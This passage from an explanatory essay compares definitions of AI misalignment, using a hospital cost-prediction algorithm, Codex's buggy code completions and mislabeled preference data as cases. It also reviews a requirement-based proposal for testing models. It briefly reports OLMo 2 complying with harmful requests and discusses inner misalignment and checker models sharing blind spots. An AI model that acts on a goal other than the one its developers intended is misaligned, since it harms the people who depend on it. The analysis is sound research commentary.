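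Gabriel thinks none of the narrower targets is sufficient, partly because people can want things that harm others. Since people also disagree about morality, he argues that the task is to find principles for AI that people with different moral views could accept as fair. This explains persuasively what is wrong with copying the panel, but it doesn't provide a measurement, and a developer who accepts it still has to choose labels and rewards.

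The hospital algorithm predicted cost, as its developers had asked. The hospital wanted to find patients who would benefit from extra care, and the algorithm did this badly for Black patients. But the hospital also wanted to save money, so its intentions do not give a simple answer to whether the algorithm was misaligned. The algorithm was more clearly misaligned with the interests of the patients who missed out on care.

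### Many requirements in place of one

*Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, October 2026) proposes treating the gap between what developers train for and what they want as a problem of generalization. The paper starts from the observation that the usual theory of machine learning explains when a model that does well on its training examples will also do well, by the same loss, on new examples of the same kind, but not when a model with a low loss will do what its developers want.

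They illustrate this with a self-driving car that learns to imitate human drivers. Many people roll slowly through stop signs, so a faithful imitator will too. Rare hazards cause a more serious problem. Suppose two models repeatedly predict what a human driver would do, and an obstacle appears in the road once in 100,000 predictions. On ordinary driving, model A's loss is 0.001 nats lower per prediction than model B's. But at an obstacle, where humans swerve, A assigns equal probability to swerving and crashing, while B assigns all of it to swerving. A's extra loss at an obstacle is ln 2, or 0.693 nats, which adds only 0.000007 to its average, so A still has the lower imitation loss overall.

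Their remedy is to replace the single objective with a large collection of requirements. Each requirement consists of a loss function ℓ, a distribution D of situations and a threshold τ for how much loss is acceptable. The aim is to find a model h that minimizes

P(average of ℓ(h, x) over situations x from D > τ),

the probability that the model violates a requirement drawn at random from the collection. In the example, one requirement could concern imitation on ordinary roads and another could limit collisions among obstacles only. A would fail the second, and better imitation could not make up for it. Once a model has met a requirement, lowering that loss further earns nothing.

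Developers would train the model on some requirements and test it on others. If losses run from 0 to 1, a developer could draw 120 new requirements and test the model on 35 situations for each. A model whose loss exceeds the threshold by more than 0.1 on over 5% of all requirements would then have at most a 5% chance of passing every test. This guarantee holds only if the developer chose the model before drawing the requirements.

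This view usefully describes a faithful model as one that has met the requirement it was trained on but may not meet all the others. It also makes the distinction between outer and inner misalignment less sharp, because it treats an incomplete objective as the result of too few training requirements, much as the red doors problem resulted from too few training mazes.

However, the guarantee covers only the collection the requirements come from. If everyone who wrote requirements for the hospital algorithm had thought in terms of costs, the algorithm could have passed them all. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua say that choosing requirements that capture people's intentions is an open problem. They suggest that an AI system could propose requirements but warn that it might have the same blind spots as the model it tests. They also leave open how many requirements a model must train on before it can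 be expected to meet new ones. So far, they offer a way to check a finished model but no assurance that training will produce a good one.

### Three cases compared

The table applies the definitions to Codex's buggy completions, the mislabeled preference pairs that made OLMo 2 comply with harmful requests, and the hospital algorithm that used cost in place of need. The Codex definition gives no clear result for the hospital algorithm, because the algorithm has no input that could indicate whether a user wants a prediction of cost or of need.

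| Definition | Buggy code completion | Mislabeled preference pairs | Cost used for need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues: the model could give what the user prefers and doesn't | Misaligned | Not misaligned with the user; misaligned if the developer's wishes count | Unclear |
| Hubinger and colleagues, Shah and colleagues: the training objective differs from the intended goal (outer), or the model's goal differs from the training objective (inner) | Outer | Outer, as far as the labels favored complying | Outer |
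| Wentworth: the best policy in training can behave badly in deployment (outer) | Outer | Outer, if complying fits the pairs best | Outer |
| Hubinger: the objective would mislead even with infinite data (outer) | Outer | Outer, if the same grader labels all the data | Outer |
| Rohin Shah's second scheme: the actual feedback was bad (outer) | Outer, if good feedback means rewarding only correct code | Outer | Outer, if the label should have recorded need |
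| Ngo: correcting a few training examples would have prevented it (outer) | Untested | Mostly outer | Outer by effort, since one decision changes every label |
| Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua: the model fails requirements it was not trained on | Fails to write correct code after buggy code | Fails to refuse harmful requests with a word limit | Fails to give equally sick patients equal scores |
| Gabriel: whose wishes or interests the behavior goes against | The user's intentions | The developer's intentions and other people's interests | The hospital's intentions, in part, and the patients' interests |
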